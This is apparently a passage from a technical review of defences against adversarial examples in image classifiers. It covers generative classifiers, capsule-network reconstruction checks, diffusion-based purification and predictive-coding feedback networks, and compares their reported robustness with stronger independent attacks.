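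At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, Yin's generative classifier scored 88.12% on clean images and 72.27% under attack. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 of similar total size scored 90.83% on clean images and 70.17% under attack. The generative classifier's lead under attack grew with larger perturbations, even though it was trained with a budget of 0.3 and the ResNet with 0.5. The two-point gain at 0.5 is weak evidence, because Yin used projected gradient descent instead of AutoAttack and chose when to stop training by checking the test set.

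Yin also generated images with both classifiers. The generative classifier's images were closer to real ones, with an FID of 50.4 compared with 61.8 (lower is better). Both sets resembled their classes, partly because Yin started the search from random images with the same average and pixel correlations as the class. Salvatore and colleagues instead started from uniform noise and stopped at 90% confidence, and most of their samples from robust networks still looked like noise. Adversarial training therefore improves a classifier's implied distribution much more near real photographs than elsewhere.

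### Agreement with people

Generative classifiers also resemble people in some of their choices. Clark and Jaini tested diffusion classifiers on pictures from Geirhos and colleagues that combine one object's shape with another's texture. When the shape counted as the correct answer, Google's diffusion model Imagen made fewer than half as many errors as CLIP. However, Burgert and colleagues pointed out that these pictures are an imperfect test of what a network relies on.

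A stricter comparison asks whether a classifier and a person get the same images wrong. Two observers who are right 90% and 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 74% of images by chance (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Error consistency measures agreement beyond this level:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers agree on 87% of images, their error consistency, κ, is 0.5. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), Jaini and colleagues found that diffusion classifiers had high error consistency with people. This is evidence about how the classifiers recognise difficult pictures. A classifier could make the same mistakes as people on those pictures and still be vulnerable to a white-box attack.

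Golan and colleagues (2020) tested likelihood-based classifiers more directly, using controversial stimuli. People rated how likely each picture was to contain each digit or object. ABS predicted their ratings best for handwritten digits, and a joint energy model did so for CIFAR-10 images, although neither fully explained the ratings. These models may have done better because they learn how images are distributed, but ABS also differs from its rivals in two other ways: it has a separate model for each digit, and it searches for an explanation of every image.

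## Reconstructing an image to detect or remove a perturbation

Likelihood-based classifiers are often slow, or inaccurate on photographs. An approach that needs less computation adds a generative model to an ordinary classifier. The generative model can reconstruct the image from the class that the classifier chose, and the system rejects the image if the reconstruction is poor. Alternatively, the generative model can replace the image with a cleaner version before classification.

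### Reproducing the image from the winning class

In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) developed the rejection method for capsule networks. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a short vector instead of a single number. The vector's length gives the network's confidence that an object is present, and its direction describes the object's pose, such as the slant of a digit. The last layer has one capsule per class, and the longest vector determines the label. Each capsule in the layer below predicts what each class's vector should be, and a procedure called routing gives more weight to predictions that agree.

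A second network, the decoder, learns to redraw each training image from the vector of the correct class. At test time it receives only the vector of the predicted class. If an attacker has made the network label a 6 as a 1, the decoder draws something closer to a 1, which differs from the input. Frosst and colleagues rejected an image if its L2 distance from the reconstruction exceeded that of 95% of clean validation images, so about 5% of clean images are wrongly rejected. Reconstructing the image takes one pass through a small network, whereas ABS searches for the best explanation under every class.

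Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) tested the method on MNIST in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*. Projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.3 produced the attacker's chosen label 86% of the time, and the check caught every case. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small L2 change, was harder to catch. The table compares three networks with equal numbers of parameters under that attack.

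| What the decoder receives | Targeted: fooled | Targeted: fooled and undetected | Untargeted: fooled | Untargeted: fooled and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winning capsule | 99% | 2% | 100% | 19% |
| The winning class's units in an ordinary network | 89% | 8% | 100% | 28% |
| All units in an ordinary network's last hidden layer | 100% | 47% | 100% | 63% |

Comparing an image with its reconstruction works much better as a check when the reconstruction depends on the label. A whole hidden layer probably still contains information about the real digit, so a decoder that uses it can often redraw the image even when the label is wrong.

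Rejecting an image is safer than mislabelling it, but people can usually label it correctly. When Qin and colleagues altered the contrast of the digits, the capsule network misread 92.0% of them. The check flagged every mistake, but people can generally still read digits altered this way.

### Attacking the label and the check together

An attacker with the network's weights can also compute the reconstruction error and follow its gradient. Both papers tested attacks that raise the target class's score while keeping this error low. These attacks produced undetected adversarial examples, but they fooled the classifier less often than attacks that ignored the check.

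Some of the altered images also began to look like the target class. When Frosst and colleagues attacked images from SVHN, a collection of street photographs of house numbers, several of those pushed towards "0" came to look like a 0. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the attack never made the capsule network classify a shoe as trousers. Qin and colleagues found that success depended heavily on how similar the original and target classes looked.

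In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) called this effect deflection. If people also see the target class, the image is no longer an adversarial example. To encourage deflection, they added two checks to the error threshold:

- The winning class must reproduce the image better than any other class does.
- The network must give the reconstruction the same label as the original input.

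In one example, the network labelled an altered 4 as a 3 but the reconstruction as a 4, so the last check detected the attack.

An attack designed for this defence fooled the network undetected 28.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Two earlier detectors had missed about 98% of attacks designed for them. The attack on this defence produced the target label 46.8% of the time, and about three-fifths of those successes went undetected, so more of the improvement came from the classifier than from the checks.

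Qin and colleagues then asked people to label 1,500 SVHN pictures, with five people per picture. The attacks had a perturbation budget of 16/255. Among the pictures that all five people labelled the same way, they chose the attacker's label for 69.7% of undetected attacks built on a separate copy of the network, compared with 14.3% for similar attacks on an ordinary network.

This is direct evidence that a generative check can force an attacker to change what a picture shows, at least for digits. However, when attacks were designed to pass the checks using a separate copy of the network, only 37.0% fooled the original, and those may have been the ones with the most visible changes. White-box attacks, which are a harder test, produced fewer deflected images. On CIFAR-10, the altered pictures did not reliably resemble the target class. The study also did not include a comparison with an adversarially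 trained network, although attacks on such networks can change what people see even when the network does no reconstruction.

Capsule networks later proved easier to fool than they had seemed. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, found that a capsule network had 17.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images attacked with projected gradient descent, while a comparable ordinary network had zero. They suspected that routing was obscuring the gradient, so they attacked the votes before routing, which reduced the capsule network's accuracy to 4.83%. A version of this attack that also lowered the reconstruction error got past the 2019 check, though some of the undetected images were visibly altered. The network in the deflection study used only one round of routing, so attacking its votes might make less difference.

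### Replacing the image before classifying it

Purification tries to recover the original image so that an ordinary classifier can label it correctly. Two early versions appeared in 2018. Defense-GAN (Samangouei et al.) used a generator that turns a list of random numbers into an image. It searched for the list whose image best matched the input, then classified that image instead of the input. PixelDefend (Song et al.) used a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and changed pixels to more probable values within a small range.

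Neither approach did well in later tests. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) list a robust accuracy of 9% for PixelDefend on CIFAR-10. They also tried a search like Defense-GAN's with StyleGAN2, a much better generator, to classify whether a face wears glasses. Accuracy was 97.76% on clean images and 10.80% under attack, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

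Their own method, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model trained only on clean images:

1. Mix the input with random noise, as a diffusion classifier does.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from that noise level, removing a little noise at each step, until it produces a clean-looking image.
3. Give this image to an ordinary classifier.

The noise is meant to drown out the perturbation, and the diffusion model then fills in the lost detail using what it learned from natural images. Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model needs retraining for a new kind of attack, which was much of the method's appeal over adversarial training.

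### How much noise to add

For CIFAR-10, Nie, Guo and colleagues ran the first 100 of the 1,000 steps that would turn an image into pure noise. This leaves the image with about 95% of its contrast and adds noise with a typical size of about 41 brightness levels out of 255, while the attacker may change each value by at most 8. But the attacker's small changes add up across the image's 3,072 values, so a perturbation that uses the full budget is still about ten times as large as the noise in the perturbation's direction. To make them equal, the defender would have to reduce the image to 28% of its contrast and add noise of about 120 levels, which would hide most of the object.

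At practical noise levels, therefore, removing the perturbation depends largely on the diffusion model not redrawing it. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) make the related criticism that noticeable differences often remain between clean and attacked images after noise is added, although DiffPure assumes the images become nearly indistinguishable.

Nie, Guo and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images always move closer together as noise increases. They also proved that the distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise. This bound is smallest when the defender adds no noise, so it describes only the drawback of adding noise.

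Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied the noise from 30 to 300 diffusion steps on CIFAR-10. With more noise, accuracy on clean images kept falling, while accuracy on adversarial images rose until about 200 steps and then declined as the object became harder to recover.

### Lower scores under better attacks

DiffPure is hard to attack because finding the gradient means working back through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. Earlier tests of purifiers often used backward pass differentiable approximation, the substitution that exposed MeanSparse. DiffPure scored 81.40% on CIFAR-10 under this kind of attack. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the substitution works well for purifiers that hardly change a clean image, such as blurring, but poorly for diffusion models, which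 change it substantially.

Nie, Guo and colleagues therefore reconstructed the gradient by solving a second equation, which needed little memory. Under AutoAttack, a smaller classifier had an accuracy of 70.64% and a larger one 71.29%, both better than the leading adversarially trained networks of the time. But the method depends on an accurate numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead traced the gradient directly through a shortened version of the purifier, and found that projected gradient descent averaged over the random noise was a stronger attack than AutoAttack. It reduced the smaller classifier's accuracy to 46.84%. *DiffAttack* (2023) used a different method and reduced it to 46.88%.

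Li, Sun and colleagues then computed the full gradient over 200 attack steps, and more steps did not lower the score further. All of these tests judged each attacked image after a single random purification. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that this understates the risk from repeated submissions. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected several errors in earlier gradient calculations and purified each image ten times. The table shows how DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell, starting from the result for the larger classifier.

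| Test at 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test with AutoAttack | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim's gradients | 51.13% |
| Full gradients, 200 steps | 45.83% |
| Corrected gradients, majority label of ten purifications | 39.45% |
| Corrected gradients, all ten purifications correct | 17.19% |

The last row applies a stricter standard than the others, but even the majority vote falls far short of adversarial training's record of 73.71%.

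Results on ImageNet at 4/255 initially held up better. Nie, Guo and colleagues reported 40.93% accuracy under attack with a ResNet-50, and Lee and Kim's attack lowered this only to 38.71%, about the same as an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (39.11%). With a wider network, however, Kassis and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy from the originally reported 44.39% to 29.69% when the majority vote of eight purifications had to be correct, and to 12.11% when all eight did.

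Purification can also weaken a classifier that is already robust. Nie, Guo and colleagues had reported that it improved adversarially trained networks, but under Lee and Kim's stronger attack, adding purification to one such network lowered its robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

### The generative model as a target

The denoiser inside a diffusion model is a neural network, and an attacker can exploit its mistakes. Kassis and colleagues prove that an attack that follows the gradient through the whole defence pushes the distribution of purified images towards images that the classifier gets wrong. The perturbation can work by making the diffusion model generate misleading features, even if purification changes the perturbation itself. Their theorem does not quantify how far an attack can push the distribution within a given budget, so the case against DiffPure rests mainly on the measured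 accuracies.

The same reasoning applies to reconstruction checks. If a defender can compute a check, an attacker with access to the model can usually add it to the attack's objective:

total loss = loss for the target label + λ · loss for failing the check

The constant λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to passing the check. If the model of how each class looks were accurate, the attacker could reach a low total loss only by adding features of the target class, which would change how the image looks to people too. This happened with many of the SVHN digits. When the model is inaccurate, the attacker can look for images where the classifier and the check are both wrong. This is easier with photographs because they are harder to model and because L2 distance is a poor measure of whether two photographs show the same thing.

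Attempts to keep the purified image faithful to the input have also made purification more vulnerable to attack. Wang and colleagues' guided purifier, GDMP, steers each denoising step towards the input to preserve the object. Lee and Kim found that it scored 38.44% without this guidance, 24.06% when the guidance compared pixel values, and 6.88% when it compared local structure. Evidently, the guidance can preserve the perturbation along with the object's details.

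MimicDiffusion generated the whole image from noise, using the input only as guidance. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. The original test left out the gradient through the guidance, although the guidance was the only path from the input to the label. When Kassis and colleagues restored that gradient, accuracy fell to 25.78% by majority vote and to 2.73% if a single wrong answer counted as a failure.

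They also built smooth, low-frequency perturbations, which are harder to remove by denoising than pixel-level static. These reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet, even with majority voting. The attack limited a learned measure of visual difference instead of the largest pixel change, so these figures are not comparable with robust accuracy under a pixel-change limit of 8/255.

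### Purifiers in 2025 and 2026

Newer purifiers are designed to better balance removing the perturbation with keeping the object. Li, Sun and colleagues trained a diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images back into clean ones, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 4.4 percentage points over DiffPure. Like adversarial training, this method requires attacked images during training.

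Other methods repeatedly adjust the image until it is probable under the diffusion model. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) combines denoised versions of the image at several noise levels. The high-noise version removes more of the perturbation, and the low-noise version restores detail. With two levels, the method scored 88.27% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the attack used an approximate gradient. Under AutoAttack with the complete purification process, it scored 71.09%.

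Adding a model of typical perturbations, trained on attacked images, raised the score in the stricter test to 87.50%. This would be far above the score of the best adversarially trained network, but the test used only 128 images, so the margin of error is about 6 points either way. The method's inventors also designed the test, and earlier purifiers lost much of their reported robustness once other researchers attacked them.

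Another result suggests that the attacks on the basic method may have missed adversarial examples. The method scored 69.21% with an L2 budget of 0.5, well below its 88.27% at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Defences usually do better under the L2 budget, because this L∞ budget allows much larger perturbations. Wesego and Rooshenas attribute the difference to the smoother distortions that L2 attacks produce. Adding a penalty on disagreement between the denoised versions raised the L2 score to 88.99%. Their explanation may be right, but an L∞ search that failed to find the best perturbations would produce the same pattern.

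Differences in testing still make new purifiers hard to compare. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models and that projected gradient descent with averaging is a more effective attack. But it uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, so that its results can be compared with those for adversarial training.

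## Networks that feed predictions back to earlier layers

A purifier changes the picture before it reaches an ordinary classifier. Generative feedback makes similar corrections inside the classifier. The network shifts the activations in its lower layers towards the higher layers' predictions, then computes the label again.

Nearly all the good results for these networks come from easier tests, which use degraded pictures or weak attacks. Blur, random noise and missing parts degrade a picture without aiming at any particular weakness. Weak attacks take a single gradient step, or are designed against a network without feedback and then used on one with feedback. A much harder test is a strong adaptive attack, which targets the whole feedback loop, including the predictions.

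### How CNN-F reaches an answer

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, introduced CNN-F, a convolutional network with feedback. Its first few layers turn the image into features h. The remaining layers turn h into a label y and also set hidden variables z, which are switches that record which units were active and which value each pooling step kept. (Pooling shrinks a layer by keeping one value from each small patch.)

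The network looks for a label, features and switches that are self-consistent, meaning that each is the most probable value given the other two:

ŷ = argmax p(y | ĥ, ẑ), ĥ = argmax p(h | ŷ, ẑ), ẑ = argmax p(z | ĥ, ŷ)

If the picture shows a shoe, the features should lead to the label "shoe", and that label should generate those features. A wrong label can also be self-consistent if it agrees with wrong features, so training also pushes the generated features ĥ to match the features h of the actual picture.

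The feedback pass starts from the class scores and works downwards through the same weights W that the forward pass uses, in reverse:

g(ℓ − 1) = W(ℓ)ᵀ (z(ℓ) ⊙ g(ℓ))

Here g(ℓ) is the generated activity in layer ℓ, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so a switch set to zero blocks its unit. Starting from all the class scores instead of a single chosen label preserves the network's uncertainty. If "shoe" and "boot" score about equally, the generated features blend the two.

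In the next forward pass, the sign of the generated activity g determines how each unit responds to its input f:

- The activation is max(f, 0) if g is positive or zero, and max(−f, 0) if g is negative.
- Pooling keeps the largest value in a patch if g is positive or zero, and the smallest if g is negative.

A unit stays active only if its input from the picture has the same sign as the feedback from the prediction, and it then outputs the input's absolute value. When the feedback is negative, for example, an input of −2 becomes 2 and an input of 2 becomes zero.

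These rules come from a theorem. Huang, Gornet and colleagues proved that a convolutional network with these activations computes exactly the p(y | h, z) that Bayes' rule gives for their generative model. The proof assumes that all classes are equally common, that the generated features always have the same length, and that a normalising sum is the same for every class. The theorem doesn't guarantee that repeated rounds will settle on a self-consistent answer.

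After each feedback pass, the network moves its features part of the way towards the generated ones:

h ← h + η(g − h)

With η = 0.1, a feature value of 2 and a prediction of 1 produce an updated value of 1.9. Later layers receive the same kind of correction. Setting η to 1 would replace the features completely with the predictions, but smaller steps made training easier and the network more robust.

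Training adds up three losses over all the rounds:

- Cross-entropy, −log p(y | h, z), which rewards the correct label.
- The squared distance between the picture's features and the generated features.
- The squared distance between forward and generated activity in the layers above, which keeps training stable.

### CNN-F under attack

Huang, Gornet and colleagues first trained a small CNN-F on clean Fashion-MNIST images. It withstood one-step attacks and 40 steps of projected gradient descent better than the same network without feedback. Training with more rounds of feedback helped, and a network trained with five rounds corrected more of its mistakes as the rounds went on. The improvement was larger for larger perturbations.

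These attacks targeted the network's first pass, before any feedback had acted. They resemble transferred attacks, because the attacker builds the image using one computation and the label comes from another. Later passes might therefore recover the correct label simply because the attacks didn't target them.

Huang, Gornet and colleagues also attacked the final output by following the gradient back through every round. This worked less well than attacking the first pass. They attributed this to the sign-dependent activations, which switch abruptly and so force the attacker to approximate their gradients, and to the repeated rounds, which make the network several times as deep.

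They next combined CNN-F with adversarial training, using two rounds of feedback on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the last column shows accuracy when the class scores are averaged over all rounds. SPSA estimates the gradient by nudging the image in random directions and comparing the outputs, so abrupt activations interfere with it less.

| Test | Same network without feedback | CNN-F, last round | CNN-F, average of rounds |
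|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 79.09% | 78.68% | 80.27% |
| Projected gradient descent, first pass | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |
| Projected gradient descent, whole loop | 42.31% | 49.35% | 55.02% |
| SPSA, first pass | 66.61% | 68.75% | 71.56% |
| SPSA, whole loop | 66.61% | 51.46% | 58.83% |
| Transfer from the network without feedback | – | 66.19% | 67.09% |

Under the attack that most damaged each network, CNN-F's accuracy was about 6.5 percentage points higher. On Fashion-MNIST, with an attack budget of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, its lead was at most 2.5 points (79.55% against 77.09%).

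SPSA and projected gradient descent give conflicting evidence about the loop. With SPSA, attacking the whole loop is 17 points more effective than attacking the first pass, as expected, because the loop produces the label. Projected gradient descent is no more effective against the whole loop than against the first pass. Using the true gradient instead of an estimate lowers accuracy by a further 24 points on the network without feedback, but by only 2 points on the last round of CNN-F. This suggests that the approximated gradient is a poor guide and that an attack with a better one would find many more adversarial examples.

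The choice of layer has a similar effect. Extending the feedback to an earlier layer raised accuracy under the whole-loop gradient attack from 49.35% to 60.48%, but lowered accuracy under the first-pass attack from 48.90% to 46.03%. Testing with only the whole-loop attack would therefore have favored the version that was easier to fool.

A stronger test would approximate the abrupt switches more smoothly, restart the search many times, and attack the intermediate rounds as well as the last. Huang, Gornet and colleagues also reported the lowest average accuracy under any single attack, rather than the share of images that withstood every attack.

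Independent retests usually lower the reported robustness. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack and compared the robust accuracy measured with it to published figures in 49 cases. The AutoAttack figure was lower in 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in 8. CNN-F appears not to have been independently retested, so the size of its true advantage is unknown.

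The comparison also leaves the cause of the gain unclear. CNN-F's adversarial training included two losses that standard adversarial training lacks. One was for classifying clean images, and the other, a reconstruction loss, pulled the features generated from an attacked image towards those of the clean one. Training an ordinary network to match clean features might produce part of the gain without feedback during classification.

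### Predictive coding added to a trained network

CNN-F has to learn its task with the feedback in place. *Predify* (Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues, 2021) instead added feedback to networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers froze the original weights, divided each network into blocks, and trained new connections from each block to predict the activity of the block below. This training used clean images and no labels.

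The network starts with an ordinary forward pass. In each later round, it updates the activity e_n of block n as follows:

e_n(t + 1) = β · F(e_(n−1)(t + 1)) + λ · d_n(t) + (1 − β − λ) · e_n(t) − α · ∇ε_(n−1)(t)

The formula has four terms:

- Feedforward drive: F is the block's original calculation, applied to the latest activity of the block below.
- Feedback: d_n is the prediction from the block above.
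- Memory: the block keeps part of its previous activity.
- Error correction: ε_(n−1) is the mean squared error in this block's prediction of the block below, and the term changes e_n in the direction that reduces it.

The starting values were β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. If the drive is 1.0, the prediction from the layer above is 0.5 and the previous activity is 0.9, the first three terms add up to 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.94. Error correction then shifts this total slightly. Without the feedforward drive, the rule is essentially Rao and Ballard's.

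The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs with added random noise, before any feedback and after 15 rounds.

| Noise level | VGG16, before | VGG16, after | EfficientNetB0, before | EfficientNetB0, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.63% | 71.47% | 77.29% | 75.35% |
| 0.50 | 35.61% | 38.59% | 57.66% | 56.24% |
| 0.75 | 16.69% | 18.46% | 37.11% | 41.05% |
| 1.00 | 5.59% | 7.05% | 17.03% | 23.59% |

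Feedback helped most when the noise was severe, but it lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy on clean images by about two points. It also moved the networks' internal activity closer to their activity on the clean photograph, although the feedback had not been trained to remove noise. The reconstructed pictures improved much less. At a noise level of 0.5, EfficientNetB0's reconstruction error fell only from 0.303 to 0.302.

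Across 19 kinds of image damage, including blur and simulated weather, the default settings reduced errors for several kinds of noise but not on average. The average improved after Choksi and colleagues tuned the four terms on images with random noise. They had more trouble with ResNets because they could not easily find one group of settings that worked for every kind of noise.

Choksi and colleagues took 1,000 images that each network classified correctly in every round and tried to make it assign a chosen wrong label. Most of the attacks used the network's gradients, and one used only its output labels. Success rates generally fell over the rounds, with some reversals, but the perturbation needed for an attack to succeed was typically only slightly larger. Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that the networks still fall far short of the best defences, and they attribute this partly to not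 using adversarial training.

### Where feedback helps with degraded pictures

A fixed amount of feedback may be too much for a clear picture and too little for a noisy one. In *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021) froze all the connections and used an optimiser to set the strength of each term for different kinds and levels of noise. As the noise increased, the optimised feedback and error correction both became stronger. In deeper networks, most of the feedback was in the lower layers, with almost none near the top.

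With separate settings for each block, accuracy under the strongest noise rose by about 6 points for ResNet18 and by more than 20 for EfficientNetB0. These gains are much larger than those from the default settings, but the comparison networks had no such tuning. Each set of values also suited a particular kind and level of noise, so a practical system would have to estimate the noise in each picture before choosing its settings.

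In *Reconstruction-guided attention improves the robustness and shape processing of neural networks*, the network generates a picture of the object it has tentatively recognised and uses it to direct attention to matching places and features. On handwritten digits with 15 kinds of alteration, it did better on average than ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and it was especially good with blur, noise and partly covered digits. Feedback in *Sparse deep predictive coding captures contour integration capabilities* cleaned up the first layer's response to noisy pictures, but this result doesn't show whether a classifier would label them correctly.

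Feedback can also help with tasks other than naming objects. *Predictive coding explains asymmetric connectivity in the brain* describes a network that finds places where a hand could grasp an object. Fifteen rounds of predictive feedback improved its accuracy at every level of random noise but slightly reduced it on clean images. The paper calls the noisy pictures "adversarial images", but the noise was random.

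Choksi and colleagues also report that predictive feedback helps a network detect illusory contours much as people do. These are edges people see where the picture has none, such as the sides of a triangle suggested by three notched discs. Filling in a missing edge is useful when part of an object is hidden, but it also shows that feedback can add something that isn't in the picture.

### How feedback can strengthen a mistake

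Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs by two cues, shape and texture. Each is +1 for a typical cat and −1 for a typical dog, and the network relies too heavily on texture:

score = shape + 5 × texture, where p(cat) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A clean picture of a cat scores 6, which gives "cat" a probability of 99.8%. An attacker lowers the texture value and leaves the shape value unchanged. After each pass, the network keeps the shape value from the picture, replaces the texture value with the one it predicts from its current answer, p(cat) − p(dog), and computes the score again.

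| Texture after the attack | First guess, p(cat) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.28 | 40% | 50% | 74% | 97% |
| −0.64 | 10% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

In the milder attack, the network's first guess is "dog", but with little confidence, so it predicts a texture of about −0.2, which is closer to a cat's than the picture's −0.28. With less evidence for a dog, the shape can change the answer back to "cat". In the stronger attack, the network gives "dog" 90% confidence and predicts a texture of −0.80. The feedback makes the picture's features more dog-like than the attacker did, and confidence in the wrong label rises to 98%.

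Without feedback, the attacker has to lower the texture from 1 to just below −0.2, a change of 1.2. With feedback, the tipping point is about −0.34, so the necessary change is 1.34, or about 12% more. The loop corrects every wrong first guess when the texture is between these two thresholds, which is useful against random noise, but an attacker who knows about the loop only has to lower the texture slightly further.

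The outcome also depends on how much the classifier relies on the fragile cue. If texture counted three times as much as shape instead of five times, the loop would always return to "cat", even if the first guess was "dog" with near certainty, because shape would be strong enough to outweigh the wrong prediction.

*Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* (Ganjidoost and Orchard, 2024) describes the same problem in terms of energy, a measure of the total prediction error. The network changes a picture until its energy reaches a low point, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. If an attacked picture is still in the correct class's valley, these changes move it back towards the original. If the attack has pushed it into the wrong class's valley, they move it further towards that class. In the experiments, the changes caused some correctly classified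 pictures to be misclassified, but they corrected more mistakes than they introduced.

Artificially strong expectations can have a similar effect without any attack. In *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples* (2020), Kim, Rego and colleagues built a model that represents a picture with a small number of active units and sends both excitation and inhibition down from higher layers. They gave it an ambiguous handwritten digit, switched on the higher units for "5" or "8", and strengthened the feedback. The model's internal picture turned into the selected digit, which they compare to hallucination.

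### Attacks that ignore the feedback

Kim and colleagues also tested their model on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The model imitates the retina with randomly firing cells, finds a sparse description of their output, and passes a reconstructed picture to an ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers added the parts one at a time, so the table shows the contribution of feedback separately from that of the other parts.

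| System | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 56.0% | 9.5% |
| With the retina model | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| With the retina model and sparse coding | 48.8% | 35.4% |
| With top-down feedback as well | 48.2% | 35.7% |

Feedback raised accuracy under attack by 0.3 percentage points, or three photographs out of 1,000. When the correct label only had to be among the network's top five guesses, feedback lowered accuracy under attack from 67.7% to 65.4%. The retina and sparse coding account for almost all of the protection.

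Even that protection is uncertain, because Kim and colleagues built the attacks using ResNet-50 alone. Heavy JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, raised accuracy on the same attacked photographs to 23.5%. An attacker who included the retina model when computing the attack, and averaged over its random firing, would probably do much better.

Ganjidoost and Orchard also use a predictive network to adjust the picture before a separate classifier receives it. They designed the attacks against the classifier alone, then ran the attacked pictures through the predictive network. For CIFAR-10 pictures that the predictive network classified correctly, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled a convolutional classifier 99.96% of the time before the adjustment and 17.48% after it. Against one-step and multi-step gradient attacks with larger perturbations, the error rate fell only from 76% to 53%. Ganjidoost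 and Orchard list this weakness as an open problem.

The successful corrections may depend little on recognising the object. The predictive network labelled only 22.59% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, yet on pictures it misclassified, its adjustments reduced the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack even further, from 100% to 8%. A network that can't identify the object can't be checking the label against a good model of that class. Its adjustments more likely disrupt a finely balanced perturbation, as blurring can, although they worked better on average than the Gaussian blur that was tested.

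Alamia and colleagues included the feedback in their attacks. They ran each version of a small three-layer network for ten rounds and measured the typical perturbation needed to force a chosen label. Versions with strong feedback required larger perturbations than the feedforward version. Error correction gave no protection on its own and slightly reduced the benefit of feedback when the two were combined. They suggest this is because the prediction errors emphasise the perturbation, the part of the picture that the network can't predict.

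This is better evidence than a transferred attack because the search followed the gradient through all ten rounds. However, the versions with strong feedback gave less weight to the feedforward drive, so the image had less influence in each round. Part of the apparent gain could therefore be gradient masking. A search with more steps and a loss that ignores the scale of the scores might reveal this.

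### Recurrence without generation

Extra connections and extra rounds of processing might each help a network resist adversarial examples, even without any predictions. *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2025) controlled for both. All the networks ran for ten rounds and had connections within each layer. Half also had connections from the top layer to the bottom one, and the researchers adjusted the designs so that networks with and without these connections had the same number of parameters. They trained several copies of each design because copies of the same design can behave quite differently.

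Under random noise, networks with top-down connections alone were less accurate than networks without them. The most robust networks combined top-down connections with dropout, which randomly silences half of the units during training. Greco and colleagues suggest that dropout stops units from depending too much on one another, while feedback keeps the resulting activity stable.

Networks with both also did best against the fast gradient sign method, which is a weak test of robustness. The networks were trained only to give labels, so their feedback was not generative. Any advantage therefore came from sending information from later layers back to earlier ones, whether or not that information resembled a prediction of the image.

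Earlier comparisons of within-layer and top-down connections were no more favourable to feedback. According to Greco and colleagues, Kietzmann and colleagues found that within-layer connections contributed more both to recognising objects and to matching brain activity. Spoerer and colleagues had mixed results with noise and partly hidden objects.

In *Deep Feedback Models*, Calhas and Oliveira (2025) feed a network's high-level output back to its input five times, with each round changing the result less than the one before. On small ImageNet images, feedback raised accuracy from 36.31% to 41.83% without noise and from 26.04% to 27.80% under the strongest noise. The gain shrank from 5.5 points to 1.8, so feedback improved accuracy in general but gave no special protection against noise. Calhas and Oliveira did not test adversarial attacks.

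The ImageNet experiment compared the feedback network with one that makes a single pass, so the extra computation could explain the gain. For medical images, Calhas and Oliveira added a version that ran for the same number of rounds with the feedback set to zero. They scored each network by the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. On five clean collections, the network with real feedback scored higher on two, lower on two and the same on one. On retina photographs with eight kinds of damage, it scored higher for seven kinds, but by no more than 0.022.

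Recurrent networks without top-down feedback did about as well as the feedback network. One of them, C-RBP, scored higher on four of the eight kinds of damage and tied on another. These results suggest that feedback helps slightly on some damaged images, but they don't show that it is clearly better than other ways to use several rounds of processing.

### Spending the computation on a larger network

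Alamia and colleagues also compared their three-layer predictive networks with feedforward versions that had larger filters, more features or more layers. The predictive networks did better at every noise level. The feedforward networks had at least as many parameters, but unlike the predictive networks, they did not get ten rounds of processing and were not tuned for the noise in the test.

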